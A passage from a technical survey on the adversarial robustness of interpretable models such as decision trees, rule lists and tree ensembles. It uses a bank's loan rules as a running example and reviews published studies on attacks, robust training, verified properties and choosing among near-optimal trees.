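The theorem can also let the attacker change so many answers that the result means little. If the bank's original rules used yes-or-no answers such as "debt above 0.60", they would have l = 2 and I = 2, so the attacker could reverse three answers. The rules use only three answers in total, and an attacker who can change every answer a model uses can flip any model. The theorem is most informative when each rule has one test, because reversing one answer is then enough, however long the list is.

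Hsu and colleagues point out that linear models have a similar weakness to rule-based models when input changes are measured by L2 distance and many rows lie close to the decision boundary.

### One reversed answer in three datasets

Hsu and colleagues also tested small decision trees on COMPAS and two credit datasets, FICO and one about credit card defaults. They collected every tree with a depth of at most four that scored within 0.01 of the best. The score combined the error rate with a penalty for each leaf. They then attacked each tree separately, letting the attacker reverse one yes-or-no feature per row.

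One tree on the credit card data withstood the attack. All the others, across the three datasets, lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy, measured as the difference between two error rates. A tree that started at about 73% accuracy, XGBoost's level on FICO in the recourse experiment, would end at 13% or less.

The way sparse trees grow helps explain such a large drop. If the last test on a path led to the same answer on both sides, removing it would save a leaf without adding errors, so the best tree never contains such a test. Two neighbouring leaves at the bottom of the tree therefore give opposite answers, and reversing the result of one test moves a row from either leaf to the other. The leaf penalty that keeps the tree readable also removes tests that would have left some rows further from a different answer.

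The original tables contain many numbers, so the researchers trained a small ensemble of boosted trees on each table and used its thresholds to turn the numbers into yes-or-no features, such as whether debt is above 0.60. Flipping one feature always counts as one change, but the change in the underlying number can be small or large. Someone with a debt of 0.61 needs to lower it by 0.01, or 500 euros on the bank's scale, while someone with a debt of 0.99 needs to lower it by 0.39, or 19,500 euros. If debts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average change needed is 0.26, and only 6% of applicants are within 0.03 of the threshold. The same rule could therefore look fragile in this test and fairly robust under a small L∞ budget.

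Some reversals also produce impossible rows. If the table has one column for "debt above 0.30" and another for "debt above 0.60", a person with a debt of 0.20 has "no" in both. Changing only the second to "yes" would mean the debt is above 0.60 but not above 0.30. A test that allows such rows makes trees look less robust than they are.

The number of reversed answers can still be the right measure for some attackers. If nobody checks the debt figure, writing 0.59 instead of 0.99 takes no more effort than writing 0.59 instead of 0.61. The 60-point losses are therefore most relevant to unchecked forms, and much less relevant to small measurement errors or to applicants who would really have to repay the money.

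### How trees compare with other models

*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on 27 small datasets, on subjects from penguins to heart disease. The researchers work for Howso, which makes one of the six. Their attack keeps each edited row within a region defined by the most similar training records, so the permitted change depends on the data rather than on a fixed ε. The tighter version uses one record and the looser version uses three. The table shows average accuracy.

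| Model | No attack | Tighter attack | Looser attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| XGBoost | 83.4% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| LightGBM (also boosted trees) | 83.5% | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 74.2% | 68.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 75.7% | 43.6% |
| Howso | 81.9% | 73.7% | 59.6% |

Under the tighter attack, the single decision tree lost 14.2 percentage points and XGBoost lost 14.3, so the tree had no visible advantage over the much less readable ensemble. Logistic regression, also readable, lost only 5.3 points. The median losses were 9.7 points for the tree and 3.8 for logistic regression, so the gap between them doesn't come from a few unusual datasets. On these tables, the model that uses a weighted sum did better than the models that use thresholds, whether or not those were readable.

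That conclusion needs some caution because the test sets were small. Half had 43 rows or fewer, and the smallest had 12, so a single row could change its accuracy by 8 points. The attack also missed some flips. On one dataset, the accuracy of Howso's model rose slightly under the tighter attack. A true worst-case attack couldn't raise accuracy, because it could always leave a row unchanged. On a hepatitis dataset, the looser attack did less damage to the same model than the tighter one. The real losses may therefore be larger, and by different amounts for different models. Howso gains little from whether decision trees beat logistic regression, so its interest in the result is less of a concern here.

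The ranking also depends on how much freedom the attacker has. Nearest neighbours, which gives each record the most common answer among similar training records, was the most accurate model under the more restricted attack and the least accurate under the less restricted one.

The earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Tree ensembles were easier to flip than linear classifiers on handwritten digits, but a random forest was more robust than four of the five neural networks on the LCLD loan data. Readability can't explain the forest's advantage, and the forest was also tested against fewer kinds of attack than the networks.

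### Networks that people can partly read

Another way to test readability is to make only part of a network readable. Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, replaced the final layers of each of three image networks with 20 fuzzy rules learned from the data, then attacked both versions with PGD and Square Attack. The table shows accuracy under PGD at the smallest budget, first for the ordinary network and then for the version with fuzzy rules.

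| Network | Clothing | Photos in 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 34.4% → 40.6% | 12.6% → 11.5% |
| VGG | 25.9% → 25.4% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| ResNet18 | 25.4% → 30.2% | 14.6% → 13.5% |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that the rules help ResNet18 and often hurt VGG. The effect also depends on the images, since it reversed for all three networks between these two datasets. On the photos, VGG's accuracy rose by a similar amount without any attack (from 49.1% to 54.7%), so its gain under attack may have little to do with robustness.

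The attack may also have been weak. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, the ordinary ConvNet kept 97.7% accuracy without any training to resist attacks, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept only 89%. In Shankar and colleagues' test, each PGD step covered 1/35 of the budget, so the attack would need dozens of steps to use all of it.

Even with a stronger attack, the study would provide little evidence about rules applied to tabular data. Its fuzzy rules work on features that the network extracts from pixels, so an attacker who changes the pixels can cause the earlier layers to pass wrong features to the rules. Fuzzy rules of this kind also respond smoothly, without the sudden jump at a threshold that makes yes-or-no rules fragile.

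Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, found a clearer benefit in a network that recognises emotions in film music. The network first predicts seven qualities that musicians can judge, such as melodiousness and dissonance, then calculates eight emotion ratings, including sadness and tension, as weighted sums of those qualities. They compared it with two black-box networks that predicted emotions from sound without learning the seven qualities, and with adversarially trained versions of both. The attack could change each value in the sound's spectrogram by at most 0.001.

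Over ten training runs, the attack increased the readable network's errors much less than those of the black-box networks. The readable network came close to the adversarially trained ones without being trained on attacked music. One black-box network had exactly the same layers as the readable one, so the layers alone can't explain the difference. The robustness came with less accurate predictions on unaltered music, where the readable network's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the black-box networks.

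The comparison is uneven because the readable network learned the seven qualities from 5,000 annotated excerpts, while the black-box networks learned from only 360. The extra music, rather than the qualities themselves, might explain some of the readable network's robustness. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train a black-box network on the same 5,000 excerpts with a less meaningful task.

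The music study is the best evidence here in favour of readable models, but it covers only one network and one task, and the network contains no if-then rules. Its readable features are also computed from the recording, so an attacker who changes the recording slightly influences its melodiousness only indirectly, whereas a loan applicant writes the debt figure directly on the form. The study therefore supports building models on features that are hard to manipulate, and a readable column in a loan application may or may not be one.

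### Learning rules that stay correct

Many banks would learn their rules from past borrowers instead of writing them by hand. Even if the learned list agrees with the correct one on nearly all ordinary applicants, the two might disagree on edited rows. Gourdeau and colleagues studied how many examples it takes to prevent this when all features are yes-or-no answers. They use the exact-in-the-ball definition, so the model must give the right answer for the edited row. If h is the learned list, c the correct one and ρ the number of answers an attacker can reverse, the robust error is

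R(h, c) = the probability that h(z) ≠ c(z) for some row z within ρ reversals of a random row x.

Their positive result covers lists with at most k tests per rule, where k is fixed. With n features, a learner can keep the robust error below any chosen level against an attacker who can reverse log₂ n answers, which is about five for 30 features and ten for 1,000. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with n, which theorists count as efficient. The result assumes a smooth distribution, in which the probabilities of any two rows that differ in one answer are within a fixed factor α of each other. Their earlier paper showed that such efficient learning is impossible without some assumption about the distribution.

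The method needs no attacked examples. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm but requires a much lower ordinary error. The proof groups the rows on which the two lists disagree by which rule decides in each list. The difficult part is showing that if a group is rare enough, the rows within log₂ n reversals of it are rare too. If the group's description contains many separate conditions, most rows are more than log₂ n reversals away from meeting them all. If it contains only a few, the proof goes through every possible setting of the features involved and repeats the argument on the simpler descriptions that remain.

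The number of examples needed is polynomial, but the exponents in the proof are enormous. For evenly distributed rows, where α = 1, the exponent for the accuracy demanded is proportional to 8ᵏ × 2^(2k²), where k is the number of tests in each rule. This expression equals 32 for one test and 16,384 for two, which would require more records than any bank could collect. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a learning method designed for robustness might need far fewer examples, so the result is best read as showing that robust learning of rule lists is possible in principle.

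The negative result applies to every learning method. Even for a single rule that joins yes answers with AND, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of reversals. With enough features, each extra reversal almost quadruples that number.

For example, suppose a bank asks 20 yes-or-no questions, the answers are random, and the right policy is to approve anyone who answers yes to ten particular questions. Only one applicant in 1,024 qualifies. With 100 past applicants, there is an 82% chance that nobody answered yes to all of those ten or to all of the other ten, in which case the bank can't tell from the data which ten questions matter. A model that declines everyone has an ordinary error of only about 0.1%. But 62% of applicants answer yes to at least five of the right ten questions, so changing at most five of their answers would make them qualify. The model would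 still decline them, so its robust error is 62% when up to five answers can change.

The two results are consistent. If each reversal multiplies the number of examples needed by four, log₂ n reversals multiply it by n², which is still polynomial. If the number of reversals the attacker is allowed grows faster than log₂ n, the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial.

Neither result gives rules an advantage over other models. The exponential requirement also applies to linear classifiers, because they can express the same AND rules. Gourdeau and colleagues report that, for every class of models studied so far, an efficient learner for ordinary data could handle log₂ n reversals too, at least when rows are evenly distributed. They left open whether this is always true.

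The positive result is also compatible with the fragility theorem because the theorem uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, not the exact one. A bank that learned the correct list perfectly would have zero robust error under the exact definition, even though reversing one answer could still change the decision for most applicants.

Converting numerical tables into columns based on thresholds also violates the smoothness assumption. A smooth distribution gives every combination of answers some probability, but no debt can be above 0.60 and not above 0.30. A bank that converts its figures this way therefore can't rely on the guarantee as Gourdeau and colleagues proved it.

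## Building rule-based models that resist small changes

The theory of robust rule learning requires more records than any bank can collect. Practical methods use the data a bank already has, and the simplest one changes how a program sets its thresholds.

### Choosing splits by their worst case

A program usually builds a decision tree from the top down. At each step it tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the test that separates the classes best. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of the two classes on one side of the test. It is 0 if a side holds only one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally mixed. To score a test, the program averages the impurity of the two sides, weighted by the number of rows in each.

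Suppose a bank has eight past borrowers.

| Borrower | Debt | Income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.60 | repaid |
| B | 0.59 | 0.70 | repaid |
| C | 0.57 | 0.55 | repaid |
| D | 0.40 | 0.18 | repaid |
| E | 0.61 | 0.20 | defaulted |
| F | 0.62 | 0.25 | defaulted |
| G | 0.63 | 0.10 | defaulted |
| H | 0.80 | 0.15 | defaulted |

The test "debt ≤ 0.60" separates the classes perfectly and lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0. The test "income ≥ 0.40" puts D among the defaulters and lowers the impurity only to 0.20, so ordinary training uses the debt test.

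Suppose an attacker can change every figure by up to 0.05. Six of the eight debts lie that close to 0.60, so the attacker can put those six borrowers on either side. In the worst arrangement, each side has two who repaid and two who defaulted. The impurity is then back at 0.5, and the debt test no longer helps separate the two groups. Nobody's income is within 0.05 of 0.40, so the income test keeps its impurity of 0.20, and robust training chooses it. The drawback is that the bank refuses D, who would have repaid.

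A program can try all 64 arrangements of six uncertain rows, but it can't try every arrangement of hundreds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, take the uncertain rows one at a time and put each on whichever side makes the test look worse. This shortcut can miss the worst case, though it usually found a more damaging arrangement than an earlier robust method. On four benchmark datasets, the L∞ change needed to flip their boosted trees was, on average, 2.78 times as large as for ordinary ones and 1.25 times as large as for the earlier method. For random forests, the factors were 3.52 and 1.7.

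### What each feature costs to change

The income test looked safe because every figure could change by the same small amount. But if the bank looks up debts in a credit register and takes incomes from the application form, an applicant can't change the debt figure but might overstate income by 0.30. The table shows how many of the eight borrowers each test still classifies correctly.

| Test | No attack | Every figure ±0.05 | Income up to +0.30, debt fixed |
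|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ≤ 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Income ≥ 0.40 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Robust training with the wrong budget would therefore have picked the test that's easier to evade. Chen and colleagues replace the single budget with one for each feature and each direction. A user can rate the cost of every increase and decrease as negligible, low, medium or high, and lower-cost changes get a larger budget. For example, they point out that buying new domain names costs a spammer less than renting new servers, and that removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft.

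They trained 19 models this way to detect harmful links on Twitter. Evading the best one cost an attacker 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary model. Flipping the cost-aware models also took larger L1 and L2 changes, although the training didn't aim at those distances. Wider allowances generally lowered accuracy and didn't always add robustness, so the user still has to try several settings.

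The factor of 10.6 is based on costs that the researchers assigned. If they misjudged what spammers pay for servers, the real gain could be much smaller. A bank could misjudge costs in the same way, but it at least knows which figures it verifies.

### Training on attacked rows

Adversarial training can also work on trees without changing how they split. Kantchelian and colleagues call their version adversarial boosting. Boosting adds one tree at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Before adding a tree, they altered each of the 11,876 training images of 2s and 6s to try to fool the current model. They then trained the new tree on the originals and the altered copies, all with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images.

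The exact integer program is far too slow for this, so they used a quick search that repeatedly changes whichever single pixel helps the attacker most. It could change up to 28 of an image's 784 pixels, by any amount. They had to deepen the trees from four levels to six to keep the error rate low. The final error rate was 0.20%, slightly lower than the ordinary boosted model's 0.25%.

An attacker had to change more pixels to flip the new model than to flip any of the other seven in the comparison. When changes were measured by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, however, the new model was easier to flip than the ordinary model. This may be because the training images contained large changes to a few pixels but no small changes to many.

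The losses under the other distances are more certain than the gain in L0. The solver couldn't finish on the new model, so the researchers report the smallest change it found within an hour. The true minimum may be smaller, which would reduce the gain and deepen the losses. A bank that retrains its model on one kind of edit should therefore test the result against other kinds.

### Rules with properties that hold for every input

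None of these methods guarantees anything about rows the researchers didn't test. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) provide such a guarantee in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. The user states a property that the classifier must have for all possible inputs, and training continues until a program has proved that the classifier has it.

Their classifier, the logic ensemble, consists of if-then rules. Each rule has a value R and conditions, such as "web workers < 1.5", joined by AND. The score F(x) is the sum of the values of all rules whose conditions hold, and a score of 0 or more means "malicious". Any tree ensemble can be written this way, with one rule per leaf, but the rules of a logic ensemble can also overlap in ways that no tree allows.

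For any two inputs x and x′, the main properties are as follows.

- **Monotonicity** in feature j: if x and x′ differ only in j, and xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, then F(x) ≤ F(x′). More of the feature never makes the input look less suspicious. (The user can also require the reverse.)
- **Stability** in feature j: if x and x′ differ only in j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c. However far the feature moves, the score moves by at most c.
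- **High confidence** for a set of cheap features: if the model gives x a probability of at least 98% of being malicious, then changing cheap features alone can't make it look harmless.

On the logistic curve, a probability of 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9. The model may use easily changed features to decide borderline cases, but changing them can't bring a score of 3.9 or more below 0.

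Two further properties extend these. Redundancy groups the features that an attacker can easily change and requires changes in more than one group to hide a clear case. The small-neighbourhood property limits how much the score can move when every feature changes by a small fraction of its standard deviation.

### The loop of proof and repair

Cryptojacking websites mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers without permission. They tend to run WebAssembly, a fast type of browser code, and many web workers, which are parallel tasks. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a classifier that uses these two features and must be monotonic in the number of workers. One of its first rules gives −1.99 to sites with no WebAssembly and at most one worker. Training then repeats four steps.

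1. **Search for a violation.** An integer program looks for two inputs that break the property. It finds a site with WebAssembly and one worker that scores higher than a site with WebAssembly and three workers.
2. **Trace the scores to their rules.** The site with one worker gets its score from a rule with value R₁, the site with three from a rule with value R₂.
3. **Add a constraint and retrain.** The constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂. The program temporarily replaces the yes-or-no tests with steep S-shaped curves so that it can follow a slope, and adjusts the rules for accuracy. Whenever the values break the constraint, it moves them to the nearest pair that satisfies it. If R₁ were 1.2 and R₂ were 0.7, both would become 0.95.
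4. **Restore the yes-or-no tests and search again.** In this example no violation remains, and training stops.

The integer program resembles the one that finds the smallest flip for a given row, except that both inputs are unknown. If the solver proves that no pair satisfies the constraints, the property holds for every possible input. Each repair also covers more than one pair of sites, because all inputs that trigger the same rules get the same score.

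For real datasets, XGBoost generates one new tree at a time, and the loop repairs the whole model before XGBoost generates the next. The constraints accumulate. The procedure always ends, but if the constraints contradict one another, it reports failure instead of returning a classifier.

### What the properties cost

Chen and colleagues tested the method on cryptojacking sites, Twitter spam accounts and spam links on Twitter. The table gives the percentage of malicious cases each model caught and the percentage of harmless cases it flagged as malicious.

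| Task | Model | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | XGBoost | 100 | 0.3 |
| Cryptojacking | Rules with four properties | 100 | 3.2 |
| Spam accounts | XGBoost | 87.0 | 2.3 |
| Spam accounts | XGBoost, monotonic | 86.7 | 2.7 |
| Spam accounts | Rules, monotonic | 83.2 | 3.2 |
| Spam accounts | Rules with five properties | 81.6 | 2.4 |
| Spam links | XGBoost | 99.0 | 1.5 |
| Spam links | Rules with high confidence | 97.6 | 5.4 |

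With all five properties, the spam-account classifier missed 18.4% of spammers, compared with 13.0% for XGBoost, and its false-alarm rate was 0.1 percentage points higher. On cryptojacking, the properties did not reduce detections but led to about ten times as many false alarms.

For spam links, the benefits of the high-confidence property outweighed its drawbacks. A classifier with the property caught 97.6% of the links while still using the four features that attackers can change cheaply. Ignoring those features would also protect against such changes, but a tree ensemble of the same size without them caught only 79.9%.

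Anyone who wants only monotonicity can use XGBoost's built-in setting, which orders the values on the two sides of each split and barely reduced the model's performance. XGBoost trains in a minute, while the repair loop took a median of 25 minutes to train the logic ensembles for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links.

How much a proven property protects depends on its constants. In the spam-account models, the stability property allows a score to move by 8 when a feature that spammers can easily change is altered. A score of 8 means a probability of 99.97%, so stability alone protects only accounts with probabilities at about that level or higher. An account at 98.2% has a score of 4 and could fall to −4 without violating the property. Redundancy helps with such accounts, but a spammer can still change two feature groups at once by shortening the profile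 text and posting fewer links.

In the cryptojacking model, the stability constant is so strict that no site can reach the 98% probability at which the high-confidence property applies. All seven features have a stability constant of 0.1, so changing every one of them moves the score by at most 0.7. Since some sites score below 0, no site can reach 0.7, or a probability of 67%. The stability property still makes evasion harder, because a site with a score of 0.35 stays flagged unless its owner changes at least four of the seven features.

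### Why the guarantee should cover every input

A robust accuracy of 90% applies only to the test set on which it was measured. If next year's applicants have higher debts, more of them may be close to the bank's limit, and the figure will no longer apply. In security, attackers can cause such a change deliberately by starting from inputs unlike any in the test set. A property that holds for all inputs, such as monotonicity, still holds after either change, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A monotonic fraud model can still get worse at recognising fraud as habits change.

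Training against attacks didn't produce such properties in practice. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks on attacked inputs, using versions of the same properties that apply only around the training rows. PGD found violations in every network for spam links and in most networks for the other two tasks. Where it found none, the property remains unproven.

Resilience is a compromise between testing a fixed set of rows and proving a property for all inputs. A model is resilient at a test row if it is robust there and also keeps its answer under attack on every similar row that the test set could have contained instead. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 0.56 and comfortably meets the bank's other conditions. With an attack budget of 0.03, the approval is robust, since the debt can rise only to 0.59. But if rows within 0.02 count as similar, a similar applicant could owe 0.58, and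 an attack could raise that to 0.61, which the model would reject. The model is therefore robust at 0.56 but not resilient.

To check resilience, a program can first mark the regions where a small change could flip the answer, which requires no data. For the debt limit, the region runs from just above 0.57 to 0.63. The program then checks whether the neighbourhood of each test row touches that region. Resilience still depends on the test set and on the definition of "similar", so it protects against a slightly unlucky sample better than against a large shift.

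### What monotonicity leaves open

The bank's original rules are already monotonic, since lower debt, higher income and fewer late payments can only help an applicant. An applicant at 0.63 could still get the loan by understating debt by 0.03, because monotonicity restricts the direction of a feature's effect but not its size. It also doesn't restrict features the user left out.

Monotonicity is useful when attackers can easily change a feature in only one direction. Malware authors often disguise a file by adding harmless content, but this can't lower the file's suspicion score if the classifier is monotonic in the right features. They would have to remove something, which might break the malware. A cryptojacking site can lower its score by running fewer web workers, but it then mines more slowly. A loan applicant can understate a debt as easily as overstate it, so verifying the debt matters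 more than monotonicity.

### Ensembles that are quick to verify

The loop proves properties of a general ensemble but requires long computations. Calzavara and colleagues restrict the ensemble so that checking a row is easy. In their large-spread ensembles, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart, where k is the budget. This rules out clashes like the one among the three voting trees, where an edit could flip either of two trees but never both.

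No edit within the budget can then move a feature across thresholds in two different trees, so attacks on different trees change different features and an attacker can add them together. To verify a row, a program separately finds the smallest change that flips each tree's vote, sorts these changes by size, and combines just enough of them to change the majority.

Suppose five trees vote correctly on a row and an attacker has a budget of 0.05. The smallest edits that flip the first three trees have sizes 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, and no edit within the budget flips either of the other two. The attacker must flip three trees to change the majority vote. Under L∞, the combined edit has size 0.04, so the attack succeeds. Under L2, it has size √(0.02² + 0.02² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.049, so the attack just succeeds. Under L1, it has size 0.08, so the row is safe. The time this check takes grows roughly in proportion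 to the size of the ensemble, whereas the problem is NP-complete for unrestricted ensembles.

Building such an ensemble is harder than checking it. Random forests reuse the same important features and thresholds so often that, in the researchers' trials, no two trees from a standard forest met the condition. Picking the right subset of trees is also NP-hard. Their program therefore trains more trees than it needs, repeatedly adds the one with the fewest conflicts, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. This can fail, particularly for large ensembles, but dividing the features into groups and training some of the trees on each group makes success more likely.

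Calzavara and colleagues report that verification takes seconds, that the ensembles are more robust than ordinary ones, and that the loss of accuracy is acceptable. Their four datasets have between 254 and 784 features, which leaves more room to keep the thresholds of different trees apart than a bank would have. With a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 0.06 apart, so at most 17 trees can use debt.

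### Choosing among equally good trees

Many small trees fit a table almost equally well. Researchers call the models within a small tolerance of the best score the Rashomon set, and a program can list the whole set for small trees. With a depth limit of five, Hsu and colleagues found an average of about 850,000 trees for COMPAS and 300,000 for FICO within 0.01 of the best score. A bank can therefore train trees without considering attacks, compute each tree's robust accuracy exactly, and use the tree with the highest robust accuracy.

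*The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2025) compared this kind of search with methods designed for a single purpose, such as robustness, fairness or privacy. On seven measures, the collection almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the specialised method. Special training therefore seems unnecessary for small trees, because the same collection can be searched for each purpose.

The chosen tree may still be fragile. Reversing one yes-or-no answer per row defeated nearly every small tree that Hsu and colleagues attacked. If every good tree for a table is fragile, choosing the most robust of them helps only a little. The search is more promising for small numerical edits, because two trees with the same accuracy can have thresholds at different distances from the applicants' values.

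Listing the near-optimal trees takes the most computation. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) that finding even the single best tree is NP-hard, and they offer a more scalable way to list the near-optimal ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes an approximation that needs far less time and memory.

### Switching trees after an attack

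The same collection allows a different defence. If a bank notices that applicants have learned to get past its tree, it can switch to another tree that is about as accurate but makes different decisions. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness. The bank doesn't have to retrain anything or work out how the attack was done.

Switching helps only if the trees disagree. Let d be the share of attacked rows on which the old and new trees give different answers. Then

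|error of new tree − error of old tree| ≤ d,

with both errors measured on the attacked rows. If an attack leaves the old tree with 25% accuracy and the new tree disagrees with it on 10% of the rows, the new tree's accuracy is at most 35%. A tree that tests debt at 0.59 instead of 0.60 is hardly a new tree, while one that relies on late payments and savings may be unaffected by false debts.

To test this, the researchers attacked the best tree on each of six datasets and gave the edited rows to all the other trees. The more a tree's answers on ordinary data differed from the best tree's, the better it tended to do on the edited rows. The rank correlation was positive on every dataset and above 0.7 on four. It was weaker on Adult and on a bank marketing dataset, where some trees that agreed with the best tree on all the ordinary rows still withstood the attack.

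In a further test on ten image networks, an attack lowered the target network's accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same images. Switching to one of them would have recovered about 18 points on average, but accuracy would still have been about 36 points lower than before the attack.

Switching to a new tree also does nothing about the loans the bank has already made. And if the bank publishes its rules, applicants can start looking for small changes that flip the new tree's decisions as soon as it is released.

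### The privacy cost

Every published tree reveals something about the people in its training data, though a small tree reveals little. Many different trees together reveal much more. Hsu and colleagues measured this with a program that tries to reconstruct the training rows from a set of trees. They trained on 100 rows at a time and released up to 200 trees. The reconstruction became more accurate as the number of trees grew. It was also more accurate for trees that disagreed than for trees that were alike, so the disagreement that switching relies on also exposes more of the training data.

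One suggested rule for deciding how many trees to release is to use the smaller of two limits. The first keeps the reconstruction error from falling more than 35% below a baseline for the dataset. The second is the point where extra trees add little robustness.

| Dataset | Privacy limit | Robustness levels off | Trees to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| FICO | 6 | 4 | 4 |
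| COMPAS | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The 35% is only an illustration, and a real bank would train on far more than 100 people, so no one should rely on these numbers. The COMPAS row does show that the privacy allowance can run out before switching has helped much. Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping the collection inside the institution and publishing little of it. If a bank publishes its rules for applicants to read, each switch uses up part of the allowance.

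### An attacker who targets several trees

An attacker who has seen several of the trees could look for one edit that makes them all misclassify an input. Hsu and colleagues tried this with up to ten trees, chosen to differ as much as possible, and searched every combination of their regions. The joint attack did less damage to the best tree than an attack on that tree alone, but more damage overall. As the number of targets grew, the best, average and worst accuracy among the trees under the joint attack all rose, because fewer edits worked against all the targets.

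The researchers add that the search takes a lot of computation, since they know of no efficient way to attack several trees at once. This difficulty gives little protection when the trees are small, because the integer program for ensembles needs only one extra constraint per tree, which makes that tree reach a leaf with the wrong answer. The ensemble is better protected if no edit fools every tree, and whether that is true depends on the data.

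A bank could also pick one of its trees at random for each application. A false figure that fools three of ten trees would then work 30% of the time. Someone who applied five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, so the bank would have to limit repeated applications. Two honest people with the same figures could also get different answers, which is hard to defend for a loan.

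### Guarantee, accuracy and readability

The table compares the methods as the studies tested them.

| Method | What it guarantees | Accuracy lost | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust or cost-aware splits | nothing by itself | usually more as the budget grows | good for one tree, poor for an ensemble |
| Adversarial boosting | nothing | none on digits | poor, with 1,000 trees |
| Monotonic XGBoost | direction, for all inputs | under 1 point on spam | poor |
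| Logic ensemble | stated properties, for all inputs | 5.4 points of detection on spam accounts | each rule readable, but up to 192 of them |
| Large-spread ensemble | fast, exact check of any row | some | poor |
| Choice among small trees | exact check of any row | within the chosen tolerance | good |
| Switching among small trees | nothing | within the chosen tolerance | good, but the rules change |

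Few people could read the models with the strongest guarantees in these experiments. That reflects what the researchers set out to build, and small trees can have guarantees too. A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, which form at most 120 pairs. The tree is monotonic in debt if no pair of leaves can hold two applicants who differ only in debt and give the better answer to the one who owes more. A program can check every pair almost instantly, and a patient loan officer could check them by hand.

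A bank could therefore list its nearly equally accurate trees, discard those that aren't monotonic in debt, income and late payments, and rank the rest by how much an applicant would have to change the unverified figures to flip the decision. No study here tested that combination. The bank would get a readable model that is proved monotonic in those three features for all inputs, and it would know the model's exact robust accuracy on past applicants, but applicants just short of a threshold could still gain by lying.
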